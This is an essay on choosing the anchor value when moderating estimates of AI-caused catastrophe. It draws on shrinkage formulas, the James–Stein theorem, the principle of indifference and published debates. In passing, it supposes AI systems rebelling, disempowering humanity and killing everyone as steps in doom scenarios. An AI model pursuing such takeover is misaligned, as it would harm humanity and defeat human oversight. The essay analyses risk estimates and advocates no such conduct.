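# Choosing the anchor when moderating estimates of AI catastrophe

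## What it means to move a probability toward an anchor

Published estimates of the chance that artificial intelligence will cause a global catastrophe, known as "p(doom)" for "probability of doom", range from nearly 0 to nearly 100%. *Here's how AI could kill us all* (Scribner, 2026) reports estimates of 99.99% from the AI safety scientist Roman Yampolskiy and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic. Yann LeCun, the founder of AMI Labs, thinks doom is much less likely than a nuclear holocaust, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists his estimate as below 0.01%.

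Suppose one person puts the probability of AI catastrophe at 90% and another puts it at 1%. A friend tells both that the question is very hard and that they should be humbler, meaning less extreme. If both accept the advice, what number should each now give?

People give this advice in both directions. *I believe some AI doomers are overconfident*, a post by a mathematics teacher on the forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who puts the probability of doom within the next 50 years or so above 50% is too sure, because so many links in the reasoning could fail. A commenter replied that someone could write the same post against people who are confident of survival, since every plan for survival can also go wrong in many ways. Another commenter, responding to the post *AI doom and David Hume*, argued that most people with estimates below 0.5% are significantly overconfident. The commenter reasoned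 that anyone who sees a better than 10% chance of later coming, with good reason, to put doom above 5% must already put it above 0.5%, the product of those two figures.

A credence is the probability a person assigns to a claim. Two people with different information can hold different credences in the same claim without either having made a mistake. A forecaster is well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often the events happen, so that about 70% of the things they put at 70% come true. An overconfident forecaster gives probabilities too close to 0% or 100%. For example, events they put at 90% might happen 75% of the time, and events they put at 10% might happen 25% of the time.

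Judging someone's calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, which we can't get for human extinction. The psychologist Philip Tetlock held forecasters accountable by defining an event, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not a very satisfactory method when the event is human extinction. A charge of overconfidence about AI therefore needs other evidence, perhaps the person's record on other questions. Sempere, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, mentions meeting someone who gave a 96% probability of AI doom by 2070 and was poorly calibrated on a training tool. That is a reason to distrust the 96%, but it doesn't tell us what probability should replace it.

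### Three events that people call doom

Adjusting a probability sensibly requires knowing which event it refers to, and "doom" has at least three definitions. Scribner notes that some people mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of human control over society.

In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) uses "x-risk" to mean only human extinction caused by AI. The term is short for existential risk, which usually covers more. The philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition, cited in *Extinction of the human species*, also includes the permanent and drastic destruction of the potential for desirable future development, so an irrecoverable collapse would count even if some people survived.

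*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), a large survey of AI researchers, asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". This wording includes outcomes in which billions of people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

Forecasting projects favour defining a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of people within five years, since observers could check whether it had happened. Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asks about a catastrophe caused by AI that kills, within five years, more than 10% of the people alive at the start of that period. At today's population, that means over 800 million deaths.

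"Extinction or permanent disempowerment" includes extinction, so over the same period it must be at least as probable as extinction alone. An event can meet the 10% threshold without being either, such as an engineered pandemic that kills a billion people but from which humanity recovers. Permanent disempowerment can also fall far short of the threshold, if AI systems take over without killing anyone.

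Deadlines differ as well. Harford quotes Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, who puts the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Gowers remarks that 30% within five years is not an extreme position in some circles. One version of the survey's question covered 100 years, and another had no deadline. Disempowerment within a century is a different outcome from extinction within a decade, so moving an estimate of extinction toward a figure for disempowerment can change it for reasons unrelated to humility.

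### The formula and its two choices

Statisticians use the word shrinkage for moving an estimate part of the way toward a chosen value. The chosen value is the anchor. The weight, w, is the share of the distance that the estimate travels:

new estimate = (1 − w) × old estimate + w × anchor

The weight w is the fraction of the distance that the estimate moves toward the anchor, so w = 0 leaves the estimate unchanged and w = 1 replaces it with the anchor. How far to move and where to move are separate choices, and a reader cannot infer either from the final number alone. *In defence of epistemic modesty*, an essay on how much to defer to other people, gives the example of a person whose credence is 0.8 "by my lights" but 0.6 after allowing for the views of their peers. Moving halfway to 0.4 produces 0.6, but so does moving a third of the way to 0.2 or two-thirds of the way to 0.5. A person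 who moves two-thirds of the way doubts their own judgment the most, and one who moves a third of the way doubts it the least.

The example also raises the question of which number to use as the old estimate in the formula. Sempere distinguishes the probability that a model or argument yields from the probability a person holds all things considered, after adding uncertainty about the model itself. Shrinkage is a step from the first to the second. If the person who says 90% has already made that adjustment, shrinking the estimate again counts the same doubt twice.

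Bayesian statistics, which treats learning as revising probabilities in light of evidence, gives a meaning to both the anchor and its weight, w. The anchor is the prior, the probability a person would assign before seeing the evidence behind the estimate, and w depends on how much evidence there is. For example, if a coin's bias is unknown and every bias from always tails to always heads seems equally likely, the prior probability of heads is 50%. If the coin then lands heads three times in a row, the observed frequency of heads is 100%, but Bayes' theorem gives 80% for the next flip. The shrinkage formula gives the same 80% with an old estimate of 100%, an anchor of 50% and w = 0.4. For this prior, w equals 2/(n + 2) after n flips, so after 98 flips it is 0.02 and the anchor hardly affects the result.

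The blog post *Error adjusted expected value* (2011) applies the same idea to catastrophes, drawing on an analysis by Holden Karnofsky of the charity evaluator GiveWell. A well-established probability, such as the chance of a large asteroid hitting the Earth within a century, should get nearly full weight, but a rough subjective guess that some new technology will destroy the world should barely move anyone from their prior. In the formula, w is close to 0 for the asteroid and close to 1 for the guess.

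Estimates of AI catastrophe look much more like the guess. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, recently gave 10 to 20% in a CNN interview that Scribner cites, but he also called such numbers wild guesses and gut feelings. Taken at his word, he should have a high w, so the answer would be mostly the prior. That would do little harm if everyone started from the same prior, or if evidence soon made the starting point irrelevant, as it does with the coin. Whether evidence can do this for AI is disputed in the discussion of *Unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities*, another LessWrong essay. A critic argues that the everyday world already contains more than enough information for an ideal reasoner to make any prior irrelevant. The essayist replies that people who disagree about AI disagree about the mechanism itself, whereas with meteors they would accept the same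 mechanism and only estimate its parameters. Both could be right, because the people who receive advice about humility are not ideal reasoners, and the prior still affects their estimates.

There is another route to the same formula, one that does not start from priors at all. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. Strictly, they argue, the report gives the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and the argument may have a flaw. The full probability is therefore

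P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if sound) × P(sound) + P(catastrophe if flawed) × P(flawed)

This has the form of shrinkage. The chance of a flaw corresponds to w, and the chance of catastrophe given a flaw corresponds to the anchor. Ord and colleagues set both at one in a thousand as an illustration, and the result is just over one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure. If they had set the chance of catastrophe given a flaw at one in a million and kept the chance of a flaw the same, the result would have been about two in a billion.

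They had some evidence for the chance of a flaw. Retractions in medical journals suggest that between 0.1% and 1% of papers would be withdrawn if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones, and that is only a lower bound on serious errors. They assumed a figure for the chance of catastrophe given a flaw, after remarking that this term is generally even harder to evaluate. Sempere includes the same unknown when he suggests how his forecasting group might break down the risk from AI, asking how probable an existential catastrophe is if the model behind the estimate is wrong.

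### Two estimates, four anchors

Suppose both people from the opening example doubt themselves equally and set w at 0.5. The anchors below are invented, and they all concern the same event and deadline as the estimates.

| Anchor | The 90% estimate becomes | The 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 70% | 25.5% |
| 20% | 55% | 10.5% |
| 5% | 47.5% | 3% |
| 0.5% | 45.25% | 0.75% |

The person who began at 90% comes down with any of the four anchors, though only two of them leave the estimate above 50%. The person who began at 1% can't tell from the advice whether to go up or down, because three of the anchors raise the estimate and one lowers it. The largest result is 34 times the smallest. Ord and colleagues say that doubt about an argument pushes very low estimates up. This is true of an estimate of one in a billion, since practically any anchor is higher, but it can't safely be assumed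 at 1%. The direction also depends on the anchor for estimates nearer the middle of the range. The 30% that Gowers mentions would rise to 40% with the anchor at 50% and fall to 17.5% with the anchor at 5%.

Changing the anchor moves both people's estimates by the same number of percentage points. The top and bottom rows differ by 24.75 points in each column, which is w times the distance between the highest and lowest anchors, although that is a much larger change relative to 1% than to 90%. The gap between the two people is 44.5 points in every row, half of the original 89. The anchor therefore affects where on the scale their estimates end up, but how much of their disagreement remains depends on w. The anchor matters more when people are humbler and choose a higher w. If both set w at 0.9, they end at 54% and 45.1% with the anchor at 50%, or at 9.45% and 0.55% with the anchor at 0.5%.

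Moving an estimate toward an anchor also can't take it past the anchor. Sempere thinks probabilities of 70 or 80% and above are probably incorrect, and writes that the higher an estimate is, the more "unknown unknowns" should shift it toward 50%. His own probability of doom is around 10%. No value of w can move an estimate of 80% below an anchor of 50%, so the rest of the drop to 10% has to come from his other objections, including his distrust of long chains of reasoning built on fuzzy concepts.

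Averaging log-odds (the logarithm of p/(1 − p)) instead of probabilities gives different results. For example, the table's 25.5% becomes about 9%. But this method doesn't determine which anchor to use either.

### The candidates

An anchor for shrinkage is a value that someone chooses deliberately, for a reason that other people can dispute. This differs from what psychologists call the anchoring effect, in which a number that a person happens to have seen pulls their judgment toward it, even if the number is irrelevant. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* describes an extreme case that looks like this effect, from work by Karger and colleagues in 2023. College graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of almost a million depending on how the researchers asked, and were much lower when the question included example odds of improbable events. The anchoring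 effect can still bias a deliberately chosen anchor. If a survey's wording pulled respondents toward some number, the survey's median reflects that bias, and so does any estimate later shrunk toward the median.

Five kinds of anchor are in common use or have defenders. The simplest is 50%, which Scott Alexander, in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, recommends for a statement about which one is totally uncertain, such as the answer to the nonsense question "are bloxors greeblic?" Equal division gives every outcome on a list the same probability, so extinction as one of 100 possibilities gets 1%, a line of reasoning that Alexander rejects. A base rate is the frequency of an event in some set of past cases, and it can depend heavily on which cases are chosen. Alexander derives about 0% from major inventions since agriculture and about 100% from species that produced a more intelligent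 successor. An expert median is the middle answer among specialists, such as the AI researchers in the survey. A forecaster aggregate combines the numbers of many forecasters into one. The forecasters can be AI systems, as in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook that Harford describes.

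## Why humility does not select the anchor

People who recommend humility seldom say which of these anchors they have in mind. Their argument usually goes something like this:

1. People's confidence tends to exceed their accuracy.
2. This estimate of AI catastrophe is confident.
3. Whoever holds the estimate should therefore moderate it.
4. Moderating it means moving it toward a particular value.

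The first three statements could all be true whatever value belongs in the fourth. Suppose two friends of the person at 90% agree that people are overconfident, that 90% is a confident estimate and that it should come down. If one uses an anchor of 50% and the other uses 0.5%, they will recommend different numbers, and they can't determine from what they agree on which number is better.

Calling an estimate confident or extreme assumes an anchor, and with lower estimates the label depends on which anchor is chosen. If the neutral value is 50%, someone who puts catastrophe at 10% is fairly confident of survival. If the neutral value is 0.1%, the same person is making a bold claim that catastrophe is a hundred times likelier than it would seem without their arguments.

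Still, the missing value might be hidden in the evidence that people are overconfident, or in the statistical theory of shrinkage.

### Quizzes with a known neutral point

Much of the evidence for overconfidence comes from quizzes in which participants choose between two possible answers to a general-knowledge question and state the probability that they chose correctly. Someone who guesses will be right half the time, so the scale runs from 50% to 100%. In many of these studies, the share of correct answers rises only from about 50% to about 80% across that scale. If the rise is a straight line, the correction is the shrinkage formula with an anchor of 50% and w = 0.4, and a participant who says 90% should have said 74%.

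The anchor is 50% here because the researcher offered two answers. With four answers, a random guess is right 25% of the time, so a participant with no idea should say 25%. If a participant with a weak hunch says 40%, an anchor of 25% lowers the estimate to 34%, while an anchor of 50% with the same weight raises it to 44%. If the participant was overconfident, the anchor of 50% makes the estimate worse.

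Estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe is different from rating one's confidence in an answer to a yes-or-no quiz question. A quiz participant gives the probability that their chosen answer is right, while a forecaster gives the probability of one particular event. Someone who flips a coin to predict whether an asteroid will destroy London tomorrow has a 50% chance of predicting correctly, even though the event itself is very unlikely.

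The quizzes also show that people are most overconfident on the hardest questions and underconfident on very easy ones. Forecasting the effects of AI is hard, so this supports moderating estimates, perhaps by a lot. It helps determine how much weight to give the anchor, but not which anchor to choose.

Psychologists have a more general way to describe miscalibration, which Hang Zhang and Laurence Maloney put forward in 2012. They suggested that people's probabilities are distorted along a curve that becomes a straight line when both axes show log-odds. *Probabilistic Inference*, a study of how people weight probabilities in different tasks, uses their formula, which amounts to

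log-odds(new) = γ × log-odds(old) + (1 − γ) × log-odds(p₀)

Here γ is the slope of the line, and p₀ is the crossing point, the one probability between 0 and 1 that the curve leaves unchanged. Used as a correction, the curve shrinks an estimate toward p₀, the anchor, on the log-odds scale, with a weight of 1 − γ on the anchor. With a slope of 0.5, an anchor of 50% moves an estimate of 10% to 25%, an anchor of 25% moves it to 16%, and an anchor of 5% moves it to 7%.

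Zhang and Maloney fitted their formula to data from many studies and found that the slope and the crossing point both varied with the task. A crossing point shared by every task would have been a good candidate for a natural anchor. For choices between gambles, a widely used formula by the economist Drazen Prelec has its crossing point at 1/e, or about 37%. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data*, which deals with people's confidence in perceptual decisions, has a default crossing point of 50%. However, its default slope is 1, which removes the term containing p₀ from the formula, so the 50% has no effect unless a researcher changes the slope.

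People's estimates can also be too moderate. In *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, 22 participants watched a sequence of displays and reported a relative frequency in the last one. Most overestimated small frequencies and underestimated large ones, though a few did the reverse. To correct the majority, a researcher would have to make their answers more extreme, moving them away from the point where overestimation changes to underestimation.

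A researcher can estimate both numbers when the true answers are known. For AI catastrophe there are no outcomes to fit, so the best substitute may be a forecaster's record on other questions. That record could show how overconfident the forecaster is, but the crossing point would partly reflect which questions happened to be in it. If 20% of the events in the record occurred, a forecaster with no other information would have done best to say 20% for all of them. Someone would still have to argue that AI catastrophe belongs with such events.

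### What the James–Stein theorem requires

Statistics does not remove the need to choose an anchor, even though one of its best-known results is that shrinking estimates toward any fixed point reduces error. Charles Stein found the basic result in the 1950s, and in 1961 he and Willard James published a simple formula.

Suppose there are k unknown quantities, and a statistician measures each of them once, with independent, normally distributed errors of variance 1. The obvious estimate of each quantity is its measurement, X. Before looking at the data, the statistician also writes down a guess, μ, for each quantity. The James–Stein estimate of quantity i is

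μᵢ + (1 − (k − 2)/S) × (Xᵢ − μᵢ)

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the measurements and the guesses. If k is at least 3, the total expected squared error is lower than with the raw measurements. This holds whatever the true values are, and however bad the guesses.

In the terms used here, the guesses are the anchors and (k − 2)/S is the weight. The measurements determine the weight, but the statistician has to supply the anchors. If the guesses are far from the measurements, S is large and the estimates hardly move, so poor guesses do no harm on average but also do very little good. The expected error of the raw measurements is k, or 18 for 18 quantities. Under the bound in Efron and Morris (1975), *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, perfect guesses reduce this to 2. If the squared distances between the guesses and the true values add up to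 1,000, the expected error is at most about 17.75. Stein advised choosing the anchor as "one's best guess", according to *From Minimax Shrinkage Estimation to Minimax Shrinkage Prediction* (2012).

Efron and Morris tested the method on 18 major-league baseball players who had each batted 45 times early in the 1970 season. They predicted each player's batting average (the share of at-bats that produce a hit) for the rest of the season by moving his early average toward the group's mean of about 26.5%, giving the mean a weight of 0.79. This version of the method estimates the anchor from the data and needs at least four quantities. It reduced the total squared error, measured on a transformed scale, from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the predictions for 15 of the 18 players.

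One of the three exceptions was Roberto Clemente, who had hit 40% in his first 45 at-bats and went on to hit 34.6%. Shrinkage gave 29%, slightly further from the truth than the raw 40%. Efron and Morris had included him deliberately as an extreme case, and they knew from other seasons that he was an exceptional hitter. The group mean was a poor anchor for him. When they limited how far any single estimate could move, his prediction became 33.4%, and the total error for the group fell a little further.

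A person with one estimate of the probability of AI catastrophe is in Clemente's position or a worse one. The theorem requires at least three quantities and concerns their total error. Efron and Morris note that with k quantities, the expected error for a single one can be up to k/4 times that of the raw measurement, or 4.5 times with 18 quantities. A person could shrink the AI estimate together with estimates for asteroids, pandemics and volcanoes, but that might reduce the total error while making the AI estimate worse. The method also requires knowing how noisy each measurement is, and nobody has measured the noise in intuitive estimates of AI risk.

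Even the direction of the shift can depend on how someone writes the problem down. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson point out in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox* that the theorem still applies if a statistician records some players' failures instead of their hits. Clemente's success rate of 40% moves down toward 26.5%. But if his failures were recorded, his failure rate of 60% would also move down toward 26.5%, which would raise his estimated success rate. Similarly, someone who added AI to the bundle could shrink either a 40% probability of catastrophe or a 60% probability of survival toward the same number, and the two results would contradict each other. Both methods reduce the expected total error, but only one can improve the AI estimate.

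The statistician must also choose the target independently of the data, a condition that people who moderate their own estimates could easily break. Perlman and Chaudhuri (2012), in *Reversing the Stein Effect*, illustrate this with a story about the starship Enterprise, whose crew know their own position but have lost the location of a space station. Since the theorem allows any target, everyone in the crew of 400 except Mr. Spock suggests one. Spock then considers picking one of the crew's home planets at random. These planets lie evenly in all directions around the ship, so a random pick gives at most a 50% chance of moving closer to the station, even with the best possible weight, and less than 50% with the James–Stein weight.

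This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the crew's targets are scattered around the measurement. A person who looks at their 90% estimate and then picks an anchor that gives a comfortable answer has a similar problem. Perlman and Chaudhuri conclude that shrinkage is only as good as the prior information behind it, and is likely to increase the error without reliable information.

### Cowen and Alexander on radical uncertainty

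In 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen and the blogger Scott Alexander argued about what follows if nobody can predict the effects of AI. In *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* (2023), a post on his blog Marginal Revolution, Cowen wrote that nobody can foresee where AI will lead, just as nobody foresaw where the printing press or fossil fuels would lead when they were new. He recommended "radical agnosticism", which treats every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. Extinction is one such scenario, so he considered it a "distant possibility", like all the others. Daily Nous (2023), a news site for philosophers, presented the post as a call for epistemic humility.

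In his reply, *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander accuses Cowen of reasoning that since we have no idea what will happen, things will be fine. He asks readers to imagine astronomers spotting a 100-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. The outcome would be as uncertain as anything could be, and few people would find that reassuring.

Alexander then considers three ways to interpret Cowen. Cowen may be relying on a low base rate, but then he needs to defend his choice of past cases. He may be dividing the probability among many scenarios, but then the result depends on how he lists them. Or he may think that a danger without proof should get a probability of zero. Alexander compares this last idea to the early response to the coronavirus, when doctors found no studies of whether it could spread between people and told the public there was no evidence that it could, although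 there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

I think Alexander is right that uncertainty by itself does not make catastrophe unlikely.

Uncertainty is compatible with any anchor, and Cowen gives no number. Alexander complains that "distant possibility" could mean 33%, which is Alexander's own estimate, or 1%. Cowen also isn't consistently agnostic, since he predicts in the same post that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad.

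Cowen has a better argument, which none of Alexander's three readings covers. He writes that it is easier to destroy than to create, so destruction is easy to describe, while it is hard to explain how a functioning society will hold together. The longer people argue about the future from scratch, the more pessimistic they become. If this is true, long discussions of AI push estimates up whether or not the danger is real, and people who have had many such discussions should lower their estimates. Unlike general uncertainty, a bias in a known direction is a reason to adjust an estimate the opposite way.

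Someone at 33% who accepts the argument could still go to 25% or to 2%, depending on how strong the bias is, and Cowen doesn't try to measure that strength. One could check whether people who argued at length about earlier dangers ended up with estimates that were too high.

Cowen also expects the relative stability of recent decades to end with or without AI, so he sees no option of "ongoing stasis" to compare AI with. That could be a reason to go ahead with AI at a given level of risk, but it doesn't affect how high the risk is.

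### Whether failure is the default

The safety researcher Langosco (2023) explains in *Uncertainty about the future does not imply that AGI will go well* why the same doubt can lead people to opposite conclusions. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of what people can do.) In a "default-success" situation, such as a commercial flight, accidents are rare and usually need several things to go wrong at once. In a "default-failure" situation, such as the first run of a new computer program, something nearly always goes wrong, and fixing one bug doesn't help much because another is enough to crash the program.

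Langosco imagines Alice, who gives a high probability of doom, and Bob, who tells her that the future is too hard to predict for such confidence. Langosco has heard versions of this conversation in which Alice was at about 10% and Bob at 0.5%, and others in which Alice was at 90% and Bob at 10%. Bob therefore treats 10% as overconfident in the first case but as suitably humble in the second. Langosco remarks that Bob's argument doesn't explain why uncertainty should limit Alice to 80% instead of 1% or 0.1%.

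On his account, Alice and Bob may be equally uncertain yet disagree about what happens when people don't know what they are doing. If failure is the default, ignorance is a reason to expect failure. A security engineer who believes a system is insecure gets little comfort from hearing that they may not fully understand it.

Langosco also sketches how someone might allow for errors in their own model and still end up with a high estimate. Their model gives 99%. It is almost certainly wrong, but most surprises would make things worse, and the good ones, such as strong regulation or unexpectedly fast progress in safety research, add up to about 10%. The final estimate is therefore 90%. (Langosco says that the numbers aren't his own, though he reasons in a similar way.) In the formula from Ord and colleagues, if the chance that the model is flawed is 95%, a final estimate of 90% implies a probability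 of catastrophe given a flaw of about 89.5%. Because that anchor is so high, almost complete doubt about the model lowers the estimate by only nine percentage points.

The strongest reply came from a commenter called titotal, who thinks success is the default. For doom to happen, people must build the AI, it must rebel, it must win, and it must then decide to kill or enslave everyone. To reach 90% overall, Alice needs about 97% for each step, given the steps before it. Langosco objected that the steps aren't independent, but withdrew this when titotal pointed out that conditional probabilities already account for dependence. So Alice can't defend 90% by saying that she is vague about the details, because she has to be very sure that each of the four steps will happen.

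That is a real burden, and whether she can meet it depends on evidence about the steps. Langosco is pretty certain that humanity would lose to a rebellious system far more capable than itself, whereas titotal finds all the proposed takeover scenarios implausible, at least in the near future. They agreed that discussing this evidence is more useful than appealing to uncertainty in general. Adjusting the steps for doubt also requires an anchor for each one. If Alice moved all four probabilities most of the way to 50%, her total would approach 6.25%, but other anchors would lead to a different total.

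Another commenter argued that success is the default because nearly all technologies developed for profit have turned out fine, which is an argument from a base rate. Langosco doesn't try to show that AI is a default-failure case and refers readers elsewhere for that. His distinction clarifies what Alice and Bob need to argue about, but it doesn't settle who is right, because the "default" is the probability of catastrophe given that their models are wrong, and that probability is the anchor.

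### Holding an estimate loosely

So far, being humble has meant changing the estimate. A person can instead keep an estimate of 10% and be more willing to revise it when new evidence arrives. Philosophers call a credence resilient if new evidence would move it only a little.

Two credences can have the same value but differ greatly in resilience, which is how well they hold steady against new evidence. For example, two people start out treating every possible bias of a coin as equally likely, and one of them then sees it land heads 45 times and tails 45 times. Both should give the next flip a 50% chance of heads. If each then sees five heads in a row, the person who had seen no earlier flips should move to about 86%, and the other to about 53%.

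Steglich-Petersen, in *Higher-Order Defeat and Doxastic Resilience*, argues that doubt about one's own judgment should often change an estimate's resilience instead of its value. In an example he takes from the philosopher David Christensen, Ava puts the probability that a Democrat will be the next US president at 70%. She knows that wishful thinking, protective pessimism or a failure to combine her evidence correctly may have affected her estimate, so she very much doubts that 70% is exactly right. But she has no idea whether it is too high or too low. It seems reasonable for her to stay at 70%, since any particular change would be arbitrary. Her doubt should instead affect how she responds to news. If she and a more self-assured friend, also at 70%, both learn something that favours the Republicans, Ava should lower her estimate further than her friend does.

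Christensen contrasts her with Brayden, a Republican who is also at 70% and learns that he tends to exaggerate the probability of unpleasant outcomes. Brayden knows the direction of his error, so he should lower his estimate. If Cowen is right that long discussion makes people pessimistic, people who worry about AI are in Brayden's position.

Overconfident people give estimates that are too extreme, meaning too far from the anchor. For an estimate of 90%, that means too high on nearly any view about the anchor, so an overconfident person who gives it is in Brayden's position. An estimate of 10% would be too low if the anchor is 50% and too high if the anchor is 1%, and a person who can't choose between these anchors is left with Ava's kind of doubt.

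Someone who puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 10% can be humble by being ready to revise that estimate. Suppose they find two accounts of AI equally plausible, one on which the risk is 1% and one on which it is 19%, so their estimate is 10%. If they then see evidence that is four times as likely on the second account as on the first, they should raise their estimate to 15.4%. If the evidence favours the first account just as strongly, they should lower it to 4.6%. Someone who was certain from the start that the risk is 10% would not revise their estimate in either case.

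Keeping a credence while doubting it differs from giving a range, because the person still has one number to act on. But this may not be enough for every kind of doubt. Steglich-Petersen leaves open whether there is a limit to how much a person can doubt a credence and still reasonably keep it. Hinton calls his own figures wild guesses, which suggests that some estimates of AI risk may be near such a limit.

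Resilience matters in practice mainly when a decision can wait. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry on *credal resilience* notes that information is usually worth more to people whose credences are less resilient, since it is more likely to change their minds. A government that must decide today whether to pay for a precaution against AI catastrophe faces the same expected loss whether it holds its 10% estimate firmly or loosely. If it can wait until next year, it has more reason to fund research first when it holds that estimate loosely.

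## Fifty per cent and equal division among outcomes

Someone who decides to change an estimate, instead of only holding it more loosely, needs a value to move it toward. The natural candidate is 50%, the probability farthest from certainty in either direction. Alexander's nonsense question in *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, "are bloxors greeblic?", is the purest case for it. A person who understands neither word has no reason to favour yes over no, so they should give equal probability to the claims that bloxors are greeblic and that they are non-greeblic. The two probabilities must add up to 100%, so each is 50%.

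Alexander adds that anyone who gives a different number can't be relying on uncertainty alone and has to present a specific case.

The argument weakens as soon as the person understands part of the question. If they learn that greeblic is a colour, they still know nothing about bloxors, but 50% now seems too high because there are many other colours. People who estimate the risk from AI understand much more than that. Someone who concludes that their whole argument about AI is worthless still knows what extinction is, and that humanity has survived every technology so far. The anchor in Ord and colleagues' formula can therefore be very different from the probability that someone who knows nothing would assign.

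### The forecast with the best worst case

Another argument for 50% applies even to questions that people understand. It uses the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who puts catastrophe at 10% scores 0.01 if it doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does. For someone at 90%, these scores are reversed. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, and every other forecast scores worse than 0.25 in one of the two cases. A forecaster who wants the best guaranteed score should therefore say 50%.

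The same reasoning extends to longer lists. Suppose that exactly one of n outcomes will occur, that a forecaster gives them probabilities p₁ to pₙ, and that the score is the sum of the squared errors on all of them. If outcome k occurs, the score is

1 − 2pₖ + (p₁² + p₂² + … + pₙ²)

The worst case is that the outcome with the lowest probability occurs. That probability can't exceed 1/n, and the sum of the squared probabilities can't be less than 1/n, so the worst score is at least 1 − 2/n + 1/n, or 1 − 1/n. The forecaster reaches this minimum only by giving every outcome 1/n. (With two outcomes the minimum is 0.5 instead of 0.25, because the sum counts the error twice, once for the event and once for its opposite.) Williamson (2018) defends a general version of the argument, that people who want to minimise their worst-case expected loss should follow the principle of indifference, which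 gives equal probability to outcomes that the evidence doesn't distinguish between.

50% is the safest forecast for extinction only if the scorer distinguishes exactly two outcomes. Suppose the scorer distinguishes three: extinction, survival with people in control, and survival without control. Giving each a probability of one third guarantees a score of 0.67. Someone who leaves extinction at 50% and gives the other two 25% each will get a worse score, 0.875, if people survive.

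The guarantee also has a drawback. If events of some kind happen 5% of the time, a forecaster who says 50% for each scores 0.25 on average, while one who says 5% averages a better 0.0475. Protecting against the worst case makes sense mainly for someone who has no idea how common such events are, and even rough evidence changes which forecast does this best. If a forecaster knows only that the true chance lies between 1% and 20%, the forecast with the lowest worst-case expected score is 20%, the end of the range nearest to 50%.

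### One event, many ignorance priors

Eva, in *Principles of Indifference*, states the principle of indifference for a partition, a list of outcomes of which exactly one must occur. A person with no relevant evidence about which of n outcomes will occur should give each a credence of 1/n, called its ignorance prior. The faces of a die also get equal probabilities, but Norton explains in *Problems for Probability* that this is because people make dice as perfect cubes and roll them with vigour so that every face is equally likely. The principle of indifference applies when nobody knows of any such arrangement.

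Early users of the principle already got different answers by describing the same problem differently. Van Fraassen gives an example in *Indifference*, a chapter of his 1989 book *Laws and Symmetry*. The orbits of the six planets known at the time all lie within 7.5 degrees of the sun's equator, out of a possible 90. Daniel Bernoulli gave each planet a 1/12 probability of doing so by chance, which makes about 3 in 10 million for all six. The naturalist Buffon compared the orbits with one another instead, counted angles up to 180 degrees, and got about 1 in 10 million. Both numbers are tiny, so the choice of method hardly affected their shared conclusion that the planets had a common origin.

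The way outcomes are divided matters a great deal for AI. Suppose a person has no relevant evidence about whether AI will cause extinction. If they list the outcomes as extinction and survival, extinction gets 1/2. If they split survival into survival with and without human control, extinction gets 1/3. Both lists cover every possibility without overlap, and the person's evidence is the same, so the principle gives one event two different probabilities. Assigning 50% to every claim doesn't help, because only one of the three outcomes can occur and their probabilities would add up to 150%.

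If a list has m kinds of extinction and k kinds of survival, equal division gives extinction a probability of m/(m + k), which can be any fraction between 0 and 1. The table shows how the estimates of 90% and 1% change if both people move halfway to the ignorance prior.

| List of outcomes | Ignorance prior for extinction | The 90% estimate becomes | The 1% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction; survival | 50% | 70% | 25.5% |
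| Extinction; survival with control; survival without control | 33.3% | 61.7% | 17.2% |
| Extinction; nine kinds of survival | 10% | 50% | 5.5% |
| Three kinds of extinction; survival | 75% | 82.5% | 38% |

With the last list, someone who starts at 60% and tries to be humble ends up more worried, at 67.5%.

The results are even stranger when the outcomes are numbers. Someone who considers every number of survivors from zero to eight billion equally likely gives extinction a probability of about one in eight billion. Someone who instead gives each human being an independent 50% chance of surviving expects four billion survivors, and gives extinction a probability with more than two billion zeros after the decimal point.

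### A hundred endings for the starship

Alexander's alien starship shows how this can make a danger seem negligible. The aliens in his example might want to share their technology, study humans, buy uranium for their reactor, convert people to their religion, or settle on Venus and ignore the Earth. They might also have died long ago and left the ship empty. With dozens more endings like these, "the aliens kill all humans" is one of a hundred, so equal division gives it 1%. Alexander jokes that he could get the figure below 0.5% if he were better at inventing scenarios.

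Of course, inventing scenarios doesn't make anyone safer. Someone with a darker imagination could list 99 ways for the aliens to kill everyone and one peaceful ending, and arrive at 99%. (Experiments have found that the choice of list also sways people's intuitive judgments.)

Alexander argues that the calculation falsely assumes that the endings are equally specific and equally likely. In one of his examples, the aliens' religion requires them to give gingerbread cookies to one civilization every 555 galactic years, and it is now humanity's turn. This is far more specific than "the aliens want to study us", so it would be odd to give both the same probability.

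His objection also limits the use of 50%. Whether the aliens will kill everyone, whether the ship is empty and whether the aliens are missionaries are all yes-or-no questions. Someone who claimed total uncertainty about each would give each a 50% chance, for a total of 150% again. Alexander doesn't apply his bloxor rule to the starship. He says that people should make a best guess, usually from base rates, though he isn't sure which base rate to use here.

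### The cube factory

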